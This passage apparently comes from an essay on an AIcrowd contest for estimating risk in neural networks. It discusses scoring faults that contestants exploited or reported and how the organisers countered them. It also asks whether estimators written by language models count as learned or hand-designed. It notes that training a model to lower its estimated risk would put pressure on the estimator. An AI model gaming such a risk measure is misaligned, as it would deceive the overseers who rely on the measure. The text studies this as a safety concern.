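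Contestants aren't disqualified just for finding a gap. AIcrowd said it would close the gap, apply the new rule to every affected submission and rerun them where needed. Several contestants helped by reporting faults or writing the fixes. One of them, mliston, disclosed a fault that undercounted some computation. mliston's best public score, 8.6 × 10⁻⁸, relied on this fault, so mliston declared that entry invalid and didn't select it for the final evaluation. mliston instead wrote up an entry that scored 1.3 × 10⁻⁷.

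The top two entries on the public leaderboard scored 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, while the next entry, ednacob's, scored 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. The top two disappeared in the final public rescore of Phase 1. *A technique census of Phase 1* describes them as "removed, not explained", and the organisers don't appear to have published a reason, so their removal isn't evidence that they exploited a fault or that a language model wrote them.

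Testing on new networks, as AIcrowd does for the prizes, solves only some of these problems. An entry fitted to the public networks should do worse on new ones, but an entry that benefits from a counting fault would benefit just as much, so somebody has to find the fault or inspect the code. The organisers used automated filters in Phase 1, but these could also reject honest work. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 submission selection & Phase 2 Launch date* (2026) therefore let teams nominate failed entries for individual review. In Phase 2, AIcrowd combines automated checks with reviews by AI agents and people. It also cut submissions from 50 to 10 per team per day, which limits how often a search can use the public score.

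These problems arose within months, even though the score was simple and the organisers could inspect every entry. A developer who trained a model to lower its estimated risk would put similar pressure on the estimator, with much more at stake.

### Hand-designed or learned?

Whether an estimator written by a language model counts as learned or hand-designed depends partly on how the model arrived at it. If the model derived a formula from the network's structure, as a mathematician would, the result resembles a hand-designed estimator. If it tried many variants and kept the ones that scored best on labelled networks, it fitted the code to examples, much as training fits parameters. Many of these estimators probably combine the two methods, for example by using a derived formula with a constant chosen because it scored well.

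One way to compare them is to ask how much information came from the examples. Suppose that a loop makes 332 attempts, the number of submissions in bgrubbs1984's campaign, and uses the score only to keep or reject each one. Each decision provides at most one bit, so the labels contribute at most 332 bits, or about 42 bytes. Pepper's trained hybrid had 392,000 parameters fitted to labelled networks. By this measure the model-written code is much closer to a hand-designed estimator, because nearly all of its content came from elsewhere. (The limit no longer applies if the model can read the test cases and their answers.)

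People discovered and wrote down much of the mathematics that language models suggest for estimators, such as Kerdock codes and cumulants. Sutton contrasted built-in human knowledge with general methods, but a language model is a general method that has absorbed a great deal of human knowledge. A successful estimator that a model developed without building on known mathematics of this kind would support his view more clearly.

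If estimators written by language models count as hand-designed, the prediction that learned estimators will replace hand-designed ones looks doubtful, since most of the best documented entries in both phases are explicit algorithms. But Sutton's broader claim could still be right if people stopped designing estimators because general methods had become better at it, even though the resulting estimators looked much like the ones people design.

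If estimators written by language models count as learned, the prediction that learned estimators will win is almost certain to come true, but it means very little. Contestants used language models for samplers, cumulant methods and trained hybrids, so almost any winner would count as learned. The label would also cover both explicit formulas and networks that read weights, and the difference between them matters for safety. People can check an explicit formula the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it, but they can't check a weight-reading network that way.

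It helps to separate two predictions. The first is that language models will do most of the design work on estimators. The contestants' accounts suggest this is already happening for random networks, although people still supply many of the starting points. The second is that the finished estimator will be a network fitted to examples. The contest has so far provided little evidence for this.

The second prediction may be more accurate for trained networks. When a reader asked for a contest on trained networks, an organiser replied that contestants could use a lot of computation in advance to fit predictors to a known distribution of trained models. The organiser expected those predictors to be much harder to outperform with mechanistic methods.
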